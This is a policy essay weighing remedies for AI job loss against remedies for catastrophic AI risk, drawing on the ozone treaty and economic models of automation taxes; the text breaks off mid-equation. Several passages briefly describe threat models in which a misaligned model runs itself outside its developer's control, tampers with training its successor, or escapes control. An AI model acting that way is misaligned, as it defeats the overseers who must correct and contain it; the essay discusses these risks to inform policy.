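# Do remedies for AI job loss and remedies for catastrophic AI risk point the same way?

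## What does each worry ask governments to do?

Fears about artificial intelligence (AI) fall mostly into two groups. Many people expect AI to take their work or lower their pay. Others, including some who build AI systems, fear that AI will kill on a mass scale or leave humanity permanently unable to control it, either because someone misuses a model or because a model acts against its operators' intentions. Each fear has led to its own demands on governments. A job-loss remedy aims to prevent, slow or compensate the loss of work or wages to AI. A catastrophic-risk remedy aims to lower the chance of mass death or a permanent loss of human control.

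Both lists of demands include slowing AI down and placing charges or limits on computing power. Whether a measure aimed at one worry also protects against the other depends on what it does to a model, and at what point in the model's life. There is a precedent outside AI for one policy doing both, since the phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals reduced a personal harm and a global one together.

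### From training to customers

A model starts in development, when a company designs and trains it and nobody outside the company uses it. To train it, the company runs huge quantities of text and other data through specialised chips, often for months, and then puts the model through rounds of practice and reward, known as reinforcement learning. The computing power this takes is called compute. Once a version works, the developer's own staff usually start using it, for instance to write code or run AI research. This stage is called internal use, and deployment begins when customers get access.

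The stages overlap. Staff may use one model to help train the next, and a company can keep a model to itself for a long time. In mid-July 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was the only user of its most capable model, which it called Model 2.

Almost all job loss from AI happens after a model is released to customers. A model used only inside its developer cannot answer an insurer's phones, though it may reduce the developer's own programming jobs. Catastrophe could start earlier, during internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two examples: a misaligned model (one with aims its makers did not intend) might set itself running inside the company outside anyone's control, or it might tamper with the training of its successor. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assesses internal use and customers'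 use separately, and rates catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment it considers there as less likely through customers' use than through internal use. Outside evaluators have also begun to examine internal use. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models (the most capable at a given time), describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

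Misuse is different because it requires access to the model. Someone who wants a model's help with a biological weapon can get that access only once the company deploys the model, unless they steal it or have an accomplice inside the company.

### The measures against job loss

| Measure | How it should work | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Workers learn skills that employers still pay for | On workers, after deployment |
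| Income support | Benefits, wage top-ups or a basic income replace lost pay | On households, after deployment |
| AI taxes | A levy on AI use, compute or capital pays for support and can make replacing people more expensive | Mostly on deployment; a levy on compute can also reach development and internal use |
| Public ownership stakes | Citizens or a public fund hold shares in AI companies and collect part of the profits | On who owns the developer, at no particular stage |
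| Limits on automation | The law reserves some tasks for people, or makes replacing them harder | On deployment, in the customer's workplace |
| Slower deployment | Regulators spread the introduction of AI over more years, so that workers have time to move | On deployment |

Which of these a person favours depends a good deal on how much human work they expect to survive. In *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, Gene Sperling, a former White House economic adviser, plans for a future in which job losses are unprecedented but most human work continues. He therefore rejects a universal basic income, an equal payment to everyone regardless of need. He estimates that leading proposals would cost more than $3 trillion a year. For about $1 trillion less, he calculates, the United States could fund or subsidise 20 million jobs in care, teaching and similar work at $75,000 each, and still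 pay for child allowances, wage bonuses, and wage insurance or training for 50 million people.

Retraining and job creation look much weaker if AI can do everything. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, work through that case with a simple model of the economy:

$$Y = F(K, G(H, AI))$$

Output depends on physical capital, which includes chips and robots, and on cognitive work, which people and AI both supply. Capital and cognitive work complement each other, so whichever grows more slowly limits output. As long as AI is a tool that needs a person, human work keeps a substantial share of income. Once AI can perform every essential task alone, cognitive work stops being scarce, and the share of income going to the owners of chips and robots rises towards 100%. Retrained workers would then compete for a shrinking share of income.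 Growiec and colleagues conclude that only measures aimed at the ownership of capital, or at the income from it, would reduce inequality for long, such as capital stakes for every citizen or a basic income funded by capital taxes.

Ownership matters so much here because it is already very unequal. Growiec and colleagues cite US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares, on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). Their conclusion is about how to divide the gains from AI that remains aligned with human aims, and they assume that such gains will exist.

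### The measures against catastrophe

| Measure | How it should work | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Compute governance | Governments monitor, limit or license chips, data centres or large training runs, without which nobody can build a frontier model | Mainly on development; rules on running models also reach internal use and deployment |
| Testing and approval | Evaluators look for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and a regulator can block a model that fails | On internal use or deployment, depending on when the test falls |
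| Pause | Developers stop building models above a set level of capability or compute for a time | On development |

Compute governance relies on large data centres being easier for governments to count and inspect than software. A company can copy software in seconds, but a large data centre needs land, power and chips from a few suppliers.

The timing of a test limits what it can catch. Apollo Research notes that, until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. By then the developer's staff may have been using it for months. In the United States, such testing still depends largely on the companies' consent, though several bills before Congress would change that. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the step, notes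 that it was voluntary, and argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

People use "slow AI down" to mean two different policies. One is slower deployment, which holds back customers' use of existing models while developers go on training stronger ones. The other is a pause, which halts development of stronger models but leaves every existing one on sale. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company chiefs who called for a slowdown in September 2026 were talking about development. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) recounts that after a run of incidents in which models misbehaved, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety, a step short of a pause. This slowdown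 would have made no difference to an office worker worried about being replaced by a model already on the market.

### How real each harm looks in late 2026

The most closely watched evidence on jobs comes from the records of ADP, an American payroll processor. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds no economy-wide job loss associated with AI. But in June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations, compared with a gap of 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap seems to come mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, with little sign of extra dismissals. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI mostly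 assists workers.

The 19% is the gap between two groups of occupations, not a fall in one. From November 2022 to June 2026, the number of young people working in the most exposed occupations fell by about 11%, while the number in less exposed ones rose by about 10%. Nearly half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and say they cannot yet tell how much of the pattern AI caused. The pattern remains when they exclude technology firms and account for interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used, and the gaps are larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. A brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, cites other work that finds weaker hiring of young exposed workers in the United States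 and Britain since 2022, so the result does not depend only on one company's payroll data.

France shows a similar pattern in hiring, but not in total employment. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that permanent hires of young people have fallen more since late 2022 in exposed occupations. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the study's figure at 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year. But fewer contracts are ending too, and total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. The evidence that AI has reduced hiring is even weaker in Canada. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, as Head Topics reported in November 2026 in *StatCan study finds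 little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. A general slump in hiring would produce the same result without AI.

AI has probably had some real effect on people trying to enter exposed occupations, though its size is uncertain, and little visible effect on everyone else. Employers expect a larger effect. *L'IA s'installe dans les entreprises françaises* (Genre and Parpais, 2026), which surveys some 7,000 French firms, finds that 67% of firms with at least 20 employees use generative AI and that firms expect a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

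In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agree with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July 2026. Their main reason is that the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and call its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

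That judgement becomes less reassuring as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered a different risk, from AI that automates AI research. It also rated the catastrophic risk from the July models as low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Evidence on this harm also differs in kind from payroll data. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, as Cotra points out, and a developer may have trained its models to do well on existing tests.

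### A plan that changes with unemployment

Because the effect of AI on jobs is so uncertain, governments could decide now what to do at each level of damage. Anthropic (2026) took this approach in an economic policy framework for the United States, published in June. Its main trigger for action is the unemployment rate, with wages, workforce participation and labour's share of national income as further signals.

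At roughly normal unemployment of about 5%, the framework proposes investment accounts for every American, which could be funded partly with shares in AI companies. Anthropic concedes that these accounts would not help someone who loses a job soon; they have to start early because they grow slowly. The framework also proposes training grants, better job matching, easier entry to licensed occupations, tax credits for firms that move staff into new roles, and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. Anthropic reports that the evidence for several of these is mixed. Wage insurance did well in an American study and less well in Canada and Germany. General government retraining has had inconsistent results, while short programmes with ties to particular employers have raised participants' incomes significantly.

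At about 10%, unemployment benefits would automatically last longer, hard-hit industries would get targeted help, and people who had run out of benefits would receive monthly payments. New entrants who had searched for work without success would also receive those payments. The hiring data suggest that young entrants are the people AI is affecting now, and someone who has never held a job generally can't claim unemployment insurance. Under the framework, they would wait for a recession-level shock before getting direct income support. In the introduction, Anthropic says that at 10% it would also back government rules and incentives to manage how fast firms displace workers, provided the rules bind every firm equally, but the list of measures for that level contains no such rule.

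If unemployment rises above its historical peaks, the framework proposes lasting income replacement, with benefits moving towards a common floor, and public spending on care, teaching and other work with people. It lists higher capital gains taxes, levies on AI use, a basic income and public investment funds as candidates, but says Anthropic is not yet ready to advocate any of them. Anthropic sells AI, so it has an obvious interest in leaving taxes on AI until last, though it also says it is willing to pay its fair share.

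A stepped plan like this suits unemployment because a government can check the rate every month and extend benefits when it rises. Catastrophic risk has no equivalent measure, and the harm may not leave time to respond. Apart from a possible levy on compute at the highest level, the framework also does not affect development or internal use, where a misaligned model could do damage before any customer had seen it. This is not a flaw in a plan for unemployment. Likewise, a test that stops a dangerous model from leaving the laboratory may be worth having even if it saves no jobs. A measure can be good policy for one harm and irrelevant to the other, so whether the remedies point the same way has to be judged one measure at a time.

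## What let one measure serve two harms in the case of ozone?

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic compounds that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, insulating foam, solvents and spray cans. They are so stable that almost nothing near the ground breaks them down. A CFC molecule lasts roughly 75 to 100 years in the air, long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light (UV) splits it and releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in a loop:

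$$\text{Cl} + \text{O}_3 \rightarrow \text{ClO} + \text{O}_2$$

$$\text{ClO} + \text{O} \rightarrow \text{Cl} + \text{O}_2$$

The chlorine atom is unchanged at the end, so it can break down another ozone molecule, and it may do so thousands of times. Ozone absorbs much of the sun's UV, so less ozone means more UV reaches the ground.

The Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *05/20/1987 (2:00pm) Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), a folder of briefing papers for Reagan's cabinet, shows what American officials expected the extra UV to do. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that each 1% of ozone lost would raise cases of melanoma, the deadliest of the common skin cancers, by 1–2%, and deaths from it by 0.8–1.5%. The evidence on other living things was thinner. In tests on soybeans, the UV expected from a 16–25% ozone loss cut yields by up to a quarter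 in three out of four varieties, but the papers projected a loss of under 10% by 2030. Experiments had also found that UV damaged the larvae of fish, shrimp and crabs, and the plants at the base of the marine food web.

CFCs thin the ozone layer, and the extra UV that gets through causes skin cancer and damages soybeans. Making fewer CFCs therefore reduces both harms, so a government worried about either one would have wanted the same policy. CFCs are also greenhouse gases, thousands of times as powerful as carbon dioxide, so cutting them slows global warming too.

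In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to halve CFC production and use over about ten years, and they later agreed to a full phase-out. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) cites two official estimates of the treaty's effects. The EPA estimates that it prevents about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration calculates that the phase-out prevents between 0.5 and 1°C of warming by 2100. Both figures depend on a guess about how much CFC the world would have used without a treaty, but both benefits would still be large if that guess were much lower.

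### Hats, sunglasses and sunscreen

The American position on the treaty was nearly much weaker. On May 20, 1987, Reagan's Domestic Policy Council, a cabinet committee, met to discuss how hard the United States should push for cuts. By the end of the following week, newspapers were reporting a proposal from Interior Secretary Donald Hodel. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Suggests Wearing Hats, Sunscreen Instead of Saving Ozone Layer*, he wanted the administration to consider a public awareness campaign, urging people to wear hats, sunglasses and sunscreen, as a possible alternative to curbing CFCs. Environmentalists nicknamed it the "Ray-Ban Plan", and several groups called for his resignation.

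This story is open to question because it began as a leak to one of Hodel's opponents, David Doniger. He was a lawyer at the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had sued the EPA to force action on CFCs. In *Saving the Ozone Layer*, from the history podcast BackStory, Doniger recalls that someone at the EPA called him just after leaving the meeting and said Hodel wanted a "personal protection policy" instead of a treaty. Doniger told two reporters, who called the Interior Department, and to his surprise the department confirmed it.

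Hodel's spokesman gave the Los Angeles Times a milder account. He said he did not know Hodel's exact words and did not deny that they stressed personal protection, but he insisted that Hodel did not especially favor the idea and only wanted Reagan to see several options. TIME's *Environment* reported that Hodel had recommended against signing any treaty, then retreated to saying that he only wanted Reagan to see several options. The briefing papers can't show what Hodel said at the meeting, since officials wrote them beforehand.

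A memo the Domestic Policy Council sent Reagan in June is firmer evidence of what his department asked for. It listed the choices and which agencies supported each. Like every other agency, Interior backed a freeze on CFCs at 1986 levels. It wanted the next step, a 20% cut, to happen only if a majority of countries voted for it after a scientific review in 1990, and it opposed scheduling the 30% cut after that. The choices did not include hats and sunscreen, though the council promised to look later at "potential non-regulatory options".

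On paper, then, Interior wanted a weaker treaty, and a freeze would have done a lot of good. Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers, using EPA figures, calculated that a freeze plus the 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 skin cancer deaths among Americans alive then or born by 2075, and that the additional 30% cut would prevent another 78,700. The chief American negotiator, Benedick (1987), suspected that Interior really wanted no treaty. *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* describes some of the department's other demands, such as participation by nearly all potential producers, as part of an effort to prevent agreement. Benedick opposed Interior in this dispute, so his reading also calls for some caution. Most likely Hodel did raise personal protection as an alternative to regulation, and his department then settled for trying to weaken the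 regulation. Reagan sided with the State Department and the EPA, and initialled the option under which both cuts would happen automatically unless two-thirds of the treaty's members voted to stop them.

Hodel's suggestion is an example of adaptation, which helps people bear the effects of a harm but leaves its cause in place. Cutting CFC production is source control, which reduces the cause.

Adaptation had some advantages. According to briefing papers in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, people's habits in the sun had increased skin cancer, so changing those habits could reduce it. Hats also protect people immediately, without an agreement with Japan or the Soviet Union. And CFCs already in the air would keep destroying ozone for decades, so people would need protection from the sun even with a treaty. Doniger agreed that people should wear hats and sun cream, but the Los Angeles Times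 quoted him as objecting that "animals, crops, fish and wildlife aren't going to wear hats and sunglasses".

The Council of Economic Advisers warned that adaptation could cost a lot even for people, because they value being able to go outdoors without covering up. It left such changes in behaviour out of its estimates, which put the benefits of the freeze and the first cut at about 100 times the cost. That ratio counted only avoided deaths from skin cancer, so any benefits to crops, fisheries and the climate were additional.

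### The trouble with the substitutes

Manufacturers replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). HFCs contain no chlorine, so they do not deplete the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. HFC-134a, for many years the standard coolant in car air conditioning, traps roughly 1,400 times as much heat over a century as the same mass of carbon dioxide. HFC emissions rose quickly as people bought more refrigerators and air conditioners, and the original treaty did not limit them.

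In 2016 the treaty's members met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to limit HFCs as well. Under the Kigali Amendment, most rich countries are to cut their use of HFCs by 85% by 2036, and most developing countries by 80% by 2045. The members had to negotiate again, 29 years after the first agreement, because the ozone rules had worked and the remaining problem was the warming caused by HFCs.

Switching from CFCs to HFCs caused less global warming than continuing to use CFCs would have, because the main CFC in refrigerators traps several times more heat than HFC-134a. HFCs also trap heat, which cancelled part of the climate benefit of phasing out CFCs. A remedy for one harm can contribute to another and still leave people better off on both counts, so each measure needs to be compared with what would have happened without it.

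A similar conflict can arise when measures to limit warming harm the ozone layer. The Council of Economic Advisers noted in 1987 that regulating other greenhouse gases would worsen ozone depletion. Carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone, and methane helps convert chlorine into compounds that don't destroy ozone. Anyone who looked only at the ozone layer would therefore count cuts in either gas as harmful, though nobody treats this as a reason to emit more.

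### Four questions for any measure

The history of ozone suggests four questions to ask about a measure that is supposed to deal with two harms:

1. Do the harms share a cause?
2. Does the measure act on that cause?
3. Does it push activity into a form that worsens the other harm?
4. Does it work at the geographic scale each harm needs?

Skin cancer and crop damage clearly shared a cause, ozone loss, and cutting CFCs addressed it. But a measure can address only part of a cause. Carbon tetrachloride, which is used to make CFCs, also destroys ozone. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Warned of 'Hole' in Its Ozone Policy* reported that the American phase-out plan was apparently based on the assumption that ending CFCs would also deal with carbon tetrachloride. Environmentalists pointed to studies showing that the chemical was also widely used as a solvent, which ending CFC production would not have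 stopped.

The hardest part of the negotiations was getting enough countries to join. The United States accounted for 27% of the world's CFC use, so it couldn't protect even its own citizens' skin by acting alone. According to the briefing papers, many developing countries were unlikely to give skin cancer much weight, because darker skin offers some protection against the most common kinds. If skin cancer had been the only harm, or if rich countries had offered nothing in return, some of those countries might well have stayed out and gone on making CFCs. So the United States supported giving poorer countries extra time to comply and restricting CFC-related imports from countries that refused to join. Every country has since ratified the treaty, as the National Security Archive notes. A country could have run a sun hat campaign without a treaty, but it would have protected only the people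 who wore the hats.

### Why two targets usually need two tools

Economists have a rule of thumb that counts against hoping for too much from any single policy. Jan Tinbergen, a Dutch economist, argued in *On the Theory of Economic Policy* (1952) that a government with several independent targets generally needs at least as many independent instruments to hit them. The reasoning is simple algebra. Suppose a government can set the strictness of one measure, $x$, and each unit of strictness reduces the first harm by $a_1$ and the second by $a_2$. If it wants to reduce the harms by exactly $t_1$ and $t_2$, it needs

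$$a_1 x = t_1 \quad \text{and} \quad a_2 x = t_2$$

The two equations share one unknown, $x$, so both can hold only if $t_1/a_1$ happens to equal $t_2/a_2$. With a second instrument that affects the harms in different proportions, the government can generally meet both targets.

The word "exactly" matters, though. A central bank may want inflation at 2% and no lower, but nobody complains that a treaty prevented too many skin cancers. If the government only wants the harms to fall by at least $t_1$ and $t_2$, and the measure reduces both, then one instrument is enough:

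$$x \geq \max\left(\frac{t_1}{a_1}, \frac{t_2}{a_2}\right)$$

One measure can serve both targets only if it is strict enough for the more demanding one. That was acceptable for CFCs because a strict measure was cheap. When a strict measure is expensive, it may cost less to combine a moderate version with a second measure aimed at the remaining harm.

One measure can't reduce both harms if $a_2$ is zero, because making it stricter then has no effect on the second harm. If $a_2$ is negative, making it stricter worsens the second harm. HFCs are close to the zero case. They do so little damage to ozone that tightening the ozone rules would not have changed their warming effect, so the treaty's members had to add a limit on HFCs themselves. The treaty now contains two instruments, as Tinbergen would have predicted.

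### The test applied to AI

Job loss and catastrophe also share a cause, which is capable AI. A model that can write and test software for hours without help can do part of a programmer's job, and similar skills would help a criminal break into computer systems or a misaligned model escape its developer's control. A model too weak to do any of this poses little risk of either harm.

AI job loss and catastrophic AI risk separate much earlier than the two ozone harms do. The same UV causes skin cancer and damages soybeans, so those paths divide only when it reaches the skin or the leaf. With AI, the paths divide soon after a developer has a working model, since job loss and most misuse come with deployment, while loss of control can start earlier. A measure that acts on capable AI before that point could in principle reduce both harms. Slower deployment acts after it, on the path that leads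 to job loss and misuse. Retraining and income support help displaced workers adapt, roughly as a hat helps someone in strong sun.

If selling a powerful model became harder, its developer might keep it in-house and use it to build the next one. That would shift activity from the stage that threatens jobs to the stage that most worries many safety researchers. Whether developers would do this depends on how much they need the revenue from customers.

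The two AI harms also differ in scale. A government can support its displaced workers whatever other countries do, although protecting jobs is harder if foreign competitors automate faster. But regulating only the models trained at home can't protect its citizens from a catastrophe that starts with a model trained abroad. In that respect, catastrophic risk resembles ozone loss more than job loss does.

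The comparison with CFCs is weakest on substitutes. DuPont, the biggest CFC maker, expected replacements to cost two to five times as much, but CFCs were a tiny part of the price of most products that used them, and a refrigerator without them keeps food just as cold. Ozone loss was a side effect that engineers could design out. A developer might likewise find a way to make a model less likely to act against its operators without making it less useful. Job loss is harder to design out, because much of AI's value to firms comes from doing work they would otherwise pay people for. A safer model might even displace more workers, since customers would trust it with more work.

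## Does slowing the deployment of AI lower catastrophic risk?

The economic case for slower deployment depends on how long people take to change jobs, and it applies even if AI is neither dangerous nor bad for workers in the long run. If insurers stop needing claims handlers, and a claims handler takes five years to move into other work at similar pay, the technology does less harm if it spreads over ten years than over two. Several economists have modeled this formally and calculated how much slowing down would be worthwhile.

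### Why firms might automate too fast

Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, start from the fact that people who have just lost an occupation usually cannot borrow against the better pay they expect after retraining. A dollar this year is therefore worth much more to them than a dollar in ten years. Automation has the opposite timing. Firms pay for it at the start, while most of the extra output comes later, as displaced workers settle into jobs where they are productive again. Write $\Delta_t$ for the change in output in year $t$ from a little more automation, negative at first and positive later. In simplified form, firms keep automating until

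$$\sum_t q_t \Delta_t = 0$$

where $q_t$ is the value that financial markets put today on a dollar in year $t$. Displaced workers put relatively more weight on the early years, when $\Delta_t$ is negative. If their weights count too, the sum falls below zero, which means that firms have gone too far. A government would want to slow them down even if it had no interest in redistributing from rich to poor.

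Beraja and Zorzi fitted a fuller version of the model to American data to find the best tax on investment in automation. The tax starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and is close to zero by year 25. It lengthens the half-life of automation (the time it takes to get halfway to its final level) from 16 years to 22. The effects were much larger in an October 2022 draft, Beraja and Zorzi (2022), where the best half-life was 46.5 years, against 20 without a tax. The welfare gain was about 4% in the draft and is 0.2% in the published version. Both versions favor slowing automation, but the twentyfold drop in the estimated gain is a good reason not to rely on its size.

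Under the tax, workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.8% of their consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. Direct payments could help the displaced workers instead, but Beraja and Zorzi calculate that matching the benefit of the tax would cost about $20,000 for the average worker. The total would be far more than the United States budgets for its existing programme for workers who lose jobs to foreign trade.

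Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, arrive at a tax of similar size by looking back at routine work in the United States, such as clerical and factory jobs. The incomes of people who held these jobs in 1985 grew 16% less by 2007 than those of comparable people in other work. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that only 2.7% a year were able to leave the disrupted jobs. They calculate that the best policy would have taxed automation at 7.5–10% from 1985 to 1995 and then let the tax fade. This would have spared the disrupted workers a welfare loss of 1–3% and might have left them up to 1% better off.

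They also asked whether slower technological progress would have helped, and found no gain, even if the government had never introduced the tax. A small tax on use discourages only projects that were barely worth doing and raises money the government can hand out, whereas slower progress makes every project less productive and raises no money. Once the best tax is in place, faster progress always increases welfare in their model, because a government that wants a gentler transition can tax more. Someone who cared only about workers and accepted this result would tax the use of AI and let the laboratories go as fast as they like. People worried about loss of control are asking for nearly the opposite. The model leaves out any danger from progress, so it can't be used to decide which group is right, but it shows that concern for displaced workers need not lead to support for slower development.

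Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, are concerned with customers. They imagine $N$ identical firms selling in the same market, where some of the customers are workers. Having AI take over one task saves a firm $s$, the wage minus the cost of the AI. It also removes some spending from the market:

$$\ell = \lambda(1-\eta)w$$

Here $w$ is the wage, $\eta$ is the share of lost pay that the displaced worker recovers from a new job or benefits, and $\lambda$ is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products. The firm that made the cut bears only $\ell/N$ of the lost sales, and its rivals bear the rest. If each further task is harder to automate than the last, with the difficulty rising at rate $k$, the share of tasks that each firm automates and the share that would maximise the firms' combined profits are

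$$\alpha_{\text{each}} = \frac{s - \ell/N}{k} \qquad \alpha_{\text{joint}} = \frac{s - \ell}{k}$$

Every firm can foresee this and still gains by automating, whatever the others do. In one example, AI costs 30% of the wage, displaced workers recover 30% of their pay, and workers spend half their income in the industry. With many competing firms, they automate twice as much as would be best for them as a group.

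A tax of $\ell(1 - 1/N)$ per automated task removes the gap. In the example, that is about 35% of the wage, enough to more than double the cost of giving the task to AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six remedies and conclude that only this tax fully corrects the problem. A basic income raises spending by the same amount however many tasks a firm automates, so it does not change the firm's decision about whether to automate the next one. By their own algebra, however, retraining would also close the gap if displaced workers recovered all their lost pay. They doubt this will happen, because workers displaced in the past have usually suffered large and lasting losses.

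The size of the gap depends heavily on where owners spend their profits. In the basic model, they spend none of their income in the industry, and the gap shrinks if they spend some there. The model covers how much firms should automate but has no time dimension, so it supports a tax for as long as displaced workers have less income than before. When AI produces more per task than a person does, the gap widens because each firm also automates to take customers from its rivals.

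### Why danger might justify a slow start

None of these models includes a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a technology that speeds up growth but might turn out to have very harmful uses. Nobody knows at the start whether it does. If disaster strikes, industries that have adopted the technology will want to go back to the old one, and some will be unable to. An industry should therefore adopt only when

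$$\text{extra output now} > \mu\,\lambda\,\eta \times \text{lifetime loss if it cannot switch back}$$

In this model, $\mu$ is the current probability that a disaster lies ahead, $\lambda$ is how quickly it would arrive if so, and $\eta$ is the chance that the industry gets stuck. Each year without a disaster lowers $\mu$, so more industries pass the test, in order from least to most potential damage.

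A worked example in Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), an earlier draft, sets the initial probability of disaster at 20%, with an average wait of 20 years if one is coming. On those numbers, the probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. Full adoption takes around 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8%. The better technology spreads more slowly because the damage grows with the technology's power, while a delay of a few years sacrifices little compared with a long future of rapid growth.

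Without regulation, firms would adopt AI too early, because they bear only part of the damage they might do. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, since pervasive disinformation, for example, could be terrible for a democracy and still be profitable for a social media company. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ by industry or, where regulators lack the information to set them, a ban on use in the most dangerous industries until the technology has a longer record.

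Their idea of a disaster is broad, and includes disinformation, cyberattacks that disrupt production, and mass unemployment. They chose 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to cover lesser harms as well. In every case, though, the damage comes from industries using the technology. The analysis does not cover a model that escapes its developer's control before anyone has bought it.

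### Would the models slow the same industries?

| Model | Slows most | Relaxes once |
|---|---|---|
| Beraja and Zorzi | Occupations where AI replaces people who have few savings and are slow to move | Displaced workers have changed occupation |
| Lehr and Restrepo | Jobs where pay falls furthest and few people get out | Workers have moved and their incomes have recovered |
| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | Competitive industries that lose a lot of custom when workers lose pay | Displaced workers have recovered their pay |
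| Acemoglu and Lensman | Industries that could do the most damage to others | Enough time has passed without a disaster |

Under the models about jobs, customer service is a natural place to slow deployment, because call centres employ many people whose work AI can partly do. But a faulty phone assistant is unlikely to kill anyone. AI that helped to design viruses would displace few workers, but one misuse could start a pandemic. Of the three fields, software development is the best candidate for a measure that serves both purposes, because the same coding skills can replace a programmer and help a criminal.

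Even there, the two approaches call for different amounts of restraint. A tax of 5–10% might dissuade a firm from a barely profitable project, but it would not deter a criminal gang that expected to steal millions. The models also differ on how to respond if AI improves faster than expected. Lehr and Restrepo would welcome the faster progress as long as the tax is in place, while Acemoglu and Lensman would usually adopt AI more slowly.

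If the catastrophe is mass unemployment, the remedies for it and for job loss largely overlap, but only because job loss is then the danger. For other catastrophes, they may not overlap. In *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, Chen (2026) models a collapse in spending caused by rapid AI adoption and calls that crisis and loss of human control "logically independent", since either could happen without the other. In three of the four models, restraint should be greatest near the beginning, so a government following them would not have to choose between slowing AI early for workers and slowing it later for safety.

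### What happens inside the developer

All of these policies act on customers' use of AI, so they would affect development and internal use only indirectly. Lower sales would leave the developer with less money for training, but serving fewer customers would also free up chips, which the developer could use to train the next model or to automate more of its research. Which effect is larger probably depends on how long the limit lasts and on whether investors will keep funding a company that cannot sell its best product.

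If development does continue at full speed, capability builds up behind the limit. Suppose that models improve at a steady rate $g$ on some measure, and that a developer holds back everything new for $D$ years. When the limit ends, the public faces a jump of

$$e^{gD}$$

If models double on that measure every year, delaying release by three years means an eightfold jump when the new model comes out. Banks and hospitals will have spent those years preparing for the weaker models already released, and regulators will have had little practice with anything stronger. Until the release, the developer has a lead over everyone else, and a thief who steals its best model gains that whole lead at once.

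A sudden jump in AI deployment would be bad for workers too, since the economic case was for a gradual transition. Lehr and Restrepo apply their model to Colombia's opening to foreign trade, in which the government cut effective tariffs by 37.5% in two years from 1990. They calculate that a quarter of the original tariffs should still have been in place in 2000. Colombia's pace would have been justified only if workers changed industries at about 20% a year, but the estimated rate was 3%. If a government held AI back for several years and then allowed everything at once, it could harm office workers in the same way that Colombia's tariff cuts harmed workers in protected industries.

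The build-up argument is sound against a delay followed by unrestricted release, but much weaker against other ways of slowing deployment. A tax on automation leads firms to use models for fewer tasks, but the models stay on sale, so anyone can test them and the public is not taken by surprise. A regulator can also lift a ban in stages. Capability builds up only if development continues, so people who want to slow both deployment and development can answer the argument, but they need a measure that slows development too. Build-up can also happen without any government limit, as happened in July with Anthropic's unreleased Model 2.

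### Learning by letting people use it

Supporters of gradual release also claim that society finds out what is dangerous about AI by using it. Acemoglu and Lensman assume, mostly for simplicity, that people learn just as much by waiting, but they acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning. Gans (2024) models this possibility in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. A planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit $b$ per period and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage $d$. The planner initially believes that AI is harmful with probability $\mu$. The more people use AI in the first period, the more likely they are to discover any harm before the second.

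If the planner can reverse adoption, adopting fully at the start is worth

$$b - \mu d + \delta(1-\mu)b$$

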